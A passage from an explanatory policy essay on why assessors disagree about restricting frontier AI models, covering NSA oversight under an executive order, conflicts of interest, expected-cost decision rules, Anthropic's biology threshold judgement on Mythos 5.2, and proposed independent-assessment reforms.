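Until such oversight exists, Anthropic has made promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model dangerous only for hacking or biology would trigger neither promise.

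Neither promise covers the case of M and N, in which a competitor has an equal model with weak safeguards. The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor, so it doesn't apply if even one is careless. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that is an intention, and the decision remains with the company. A regulator with power over every developer could require safeguards on both models without waiting for either company to go first.

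No such regulator exists, and the most serious objection to industry-wide limits is that a national regulator would have no power over weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with no model, 4% with the open model Kimi, and 5% with M or N. If a government put perfect safeguards on both M and N, the attacker could still use Kimi. The safeguards would therefore lower the risk by one percentage point instead of three, and only until somebody published an open model as good as M.

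## Why assessors reach different verdicts

Two assessors can agree on the baseline, accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to restrict a model. One may have seen evidence that the other hasn't, such as an intelligence agency's findings. They may stand to gain from different verdicts. They may also disagree about how likely harm has to be before a restriction is worth its drawbacks.

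### Evidence that only one side can see

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) notes that officials have to tell developers the results only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that a company can't refuse to have its model labelled as covered, even if it declines to take part in the programme.

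Secrecy has a purpose here. Attackers could use a published benchmark that contained unrepaired flaws, and developers could train their models on it.

The NSA wants more access than the order gives it. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't name the companies. "Access" could mean anything from using a company's ordinary service to running the model on government machines. Testers who use the ordinary service may measure the company's safeguards more than the model itself.

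Accounts conflict over what the NSA does with its access. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It also reports that the administration asked companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed having asked for a pause.

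The day before VandeHei's report appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. Their statement named no algorithms. Outsiders cannot estimate marginal uplift from the statement alone, because uplift depends on which systems are exposed and whether a hostile state already knows about the weaknesses. The NSA is better placed to judge both.

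Agencies within the government also have unequal information. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers had Mythos Preview, while CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, did not. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings, and asked that publication continue. CAISI did publish more assessments of Chinese models that summer.

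Companies have internal logs and unreleased models that officials may never see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, its biological filters did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors, and the same setting switched off the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Those contractors had an effectively 100% chance of getting past the filters, but an outsider who tested only the public product would have estimated a far lower one. Anthropic also overlooked the problem in its February 2026 risk report.

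Published risk reports also leave out some material. Anthropic reserves the right to remove material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, and promises to mark each removal. In August it removed one incident entirely. Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review the draft. According to that review, the incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and an outline of it could have been published.

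Assessors can still disagree after seeing the missing material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public information about a different danger, AI that automates research. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk.

### Who gains from which verdict

A developer earns money by releasing a model, so it usually gains from a finding of low uplift. An alarming finding can also help the developer by advertising what the model can do, and a competitor may profit from one too. Axios reported that OpenAI was promoting GPT-5.4-Cyber to government offices in the United States and abroad while Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview.

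The security companies that tested Mythos's findings reported results that suit their own products. AISLE, which found that cheap models can recognise the flaws, has a product that combines ordinary models with a good scaffold. Semgrep, which found that models given no hints mostly miss them, sells code-scanning tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's work when he called Mythos marketing hype, appears from LinkedIn to be an adviser to AISLE. Readers should know about these ties, but the two companies' results differed because of the hints.

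Amazon's position is more complicated because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but also develops competing models. Reporting the Fable 5 bypass could have hurt Amazon as an investor and helped it as a competitor. Amazon also had an ordinary reason to report the flaw, which might have endangered its own systems. Nobody can tell from these interests whether the bypass was serious, but repeating the experiment would help. The one outside expert known to have read Amazon's paper got it from Anthropic, which also had an interest in the answer.

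Government agencies also have interests. The public may blame an agency for an attack it failed to prevent, but people who would have benefited from an earlier release seldom know what they missed. The NSA also uses the models it assesses. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency is trying out Mythos to test American military defences and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency doing this work might value a model more if its targets can't use it to repair their systems.

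An interested party can still be right. The useful question is how likely it would have been to make the same statement if the statement were false. Suppose a developer would announce that its model adds little 90% of the time when this is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Someone who started at 50% should then move only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Anthropic's disclosure about its filters deserves more weight than such an announcement, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure.

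### How likely harm has to be

A restriction has a cost even if the model turns out to be harmless. Let p be the probability that the model causes a certain harm, H the size of that harm and C the cost of restricting the model. If the restriction would prevent the harm completely, it is justified when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

Suppose two assessors agree that p is 5% and H is $1 billion, so the expected harm is $50 million. One thinks the restriction would cost $20 million. Her ratio of C to H is 2%, so she restricts the model. The other counts more of the work that legitimate users would lose and puts the cost at $100 million. His ratio is 10%, so he doesn't restrict it. They have the same evidence about the danger, and new evidence would lead them to the same decision only if it moved p below 2% or above 10%.

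H should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If an open-weight model is about to offer the same help, and the restriction would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the first assessor's ratio rises from 2% to 8%. She would then leave the model unrestricted too. Assessors who seem to differ in caution may therefore be disagreeing about how soon other models will offer the same help.

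Interests can change the ratio an assessor uses even when everyone reports test results accurately. An official who expects blame for the whole $1 billion, but for only a fifth of the $100 million, will act as if the ratio were 2% instead of 10%. A developer makes the opposite mistake if it counts all its lost sales but little of the harm to others. Political pressure can also push officials towards release. President Trump rejected an earlier draft of the executive order that gave the government 90 days with a model. Breaking Defense quotes David Sacks praising the change to 30 days because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases".

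Nobody knows p exactly, so the verdict can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence is compatible with anything from 1% to 8%, and everyone accepts a threshold ratio of 5%. If officials have to show that the model is dangerous, it stays on sale, because p could be as low as 1%. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, officials restrict it, because p could be as high as 8%.

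Assessors sometimes require evidence of added risk before restricting a model, and sometimes require evidence of safety before leaving it unrestricted. NTIA left open weights unrestricted in 2024 because there was too little evidence of marginal risk. Anthropic applied the second standard when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025, explaining that it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic objected to a shutdown, arguing that the researchers had shown nothing unusual. These positions can be consistent, because a smaller probability of harm is enough to justify filtering a few topics, which is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product.

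### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, alongside Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

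Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, nearly double the 8.4 days estimated in the tests of Claude Opus 5.5. But the plans were still poor. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed that the model was below CB-2 but objected to the method. Anthropic had not made clear what score would cross the threshold. He also doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened, because each model looks modestly better than the last until somebody finds a way around the remaining weaknesses.

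Much of the argument depends on those weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers to several that the company had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. If a better scaffold or a human colleague could correct them, a model might cross the threshold without further training.

Outside reviewers had reached a similar position on Mythos 5.1 in *Review of the CB risk determination*. They accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found that it depended heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They also estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources in one automated test, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other dangers.

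An assessor's verdict depends as much on the wording of the threshold as on the scores. Anthropic previously asked whether a model could "significantly help" the relevant actors, and now asks whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that, in August, Anthropic thought its models might already provide significant uplift to such actors without meeting the new definition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon.

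The decision rule shows why doubts about the method matter even when everybody accepts the result. Return to the assessors with ratios of 2% and 10%, and offer them a $5 million test that would settle whether the model is dangerous. The first now spends $20 million on a restriction. With the test, she would expect to spend

5 + 0.05 × 20 = $6 million

The second now faces $50 million of expected harm, which the test would replace with an expected cost of

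5 + 0.05 × 100 = $10 million

Both should want the test, although they disagree about the restriction. Now suppose that it misses 40% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 5% only to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) = 2.1%

That is still above 2%, so the first assessor would restrict the model whatever the test result, and for her the test is a waste of money. The second assessor would still find it useful.

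### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It suggests adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for money. These centres could catch technical errors without publishing secret tests. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

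Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* proposes federal accreditation for private assessors. Accreditation would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, and Anthropic already has some for its own outside reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, nor can its reviewers have close personal relationships with anyone there. The weakness is that a full outside review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so the rules may not apply to a model dangerous only in biology. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report.

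Publishing the criteria would make a decision easier to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the qualifications for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to covered models. The government could go further and publish the hostile actor, baseline and pass mark it uses to assess models, while keeping the test questions secret. Developers might then aim just below the mark, so the testers would need to change the questions often.

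Joint testing deals with unequal information more directly, because it combines an intelligence agency's greater knowledge of real attackers with a developer's greater knowledge of how to get the best out of its model. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. Rosen and Covino nevertheless think CAISI's agreements were designed for models headed for release, and want them to cover models that companies keep for internal use. They also recommend more joint evaluations between CAISI and Britain's AISI. The partners should still run some tests separately, because a mistake in a shared set-up would give both of them the same wrong answer.

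Before a release, assessors could also register which result would change their minds, when they expect an open model to catch up, and how many attacks of a certain kind they expect. This would make it harder to move a threshold after seeing the score, which Mowshowitz expects companies to do whenever crossing it seems harmless.

Predictions about rare disasters take a long time to check. Suppose one assessor gives each release a 5% chance of leading to a serious attack, and another gives it 20%. One release without an attack favours the first estimate by only 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, and ten such releases, if independent, favour it by about 5.6 to 1. Predictions about open models catching up or testers finding a jailbreak can be checked within months, so officials would learn sooner whose judgement is reliable. Each assessor should also register the ratio of C to H. If one writes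 2% and the other 10%, officials will know before commissioning another test that it may not settle the disagreement.
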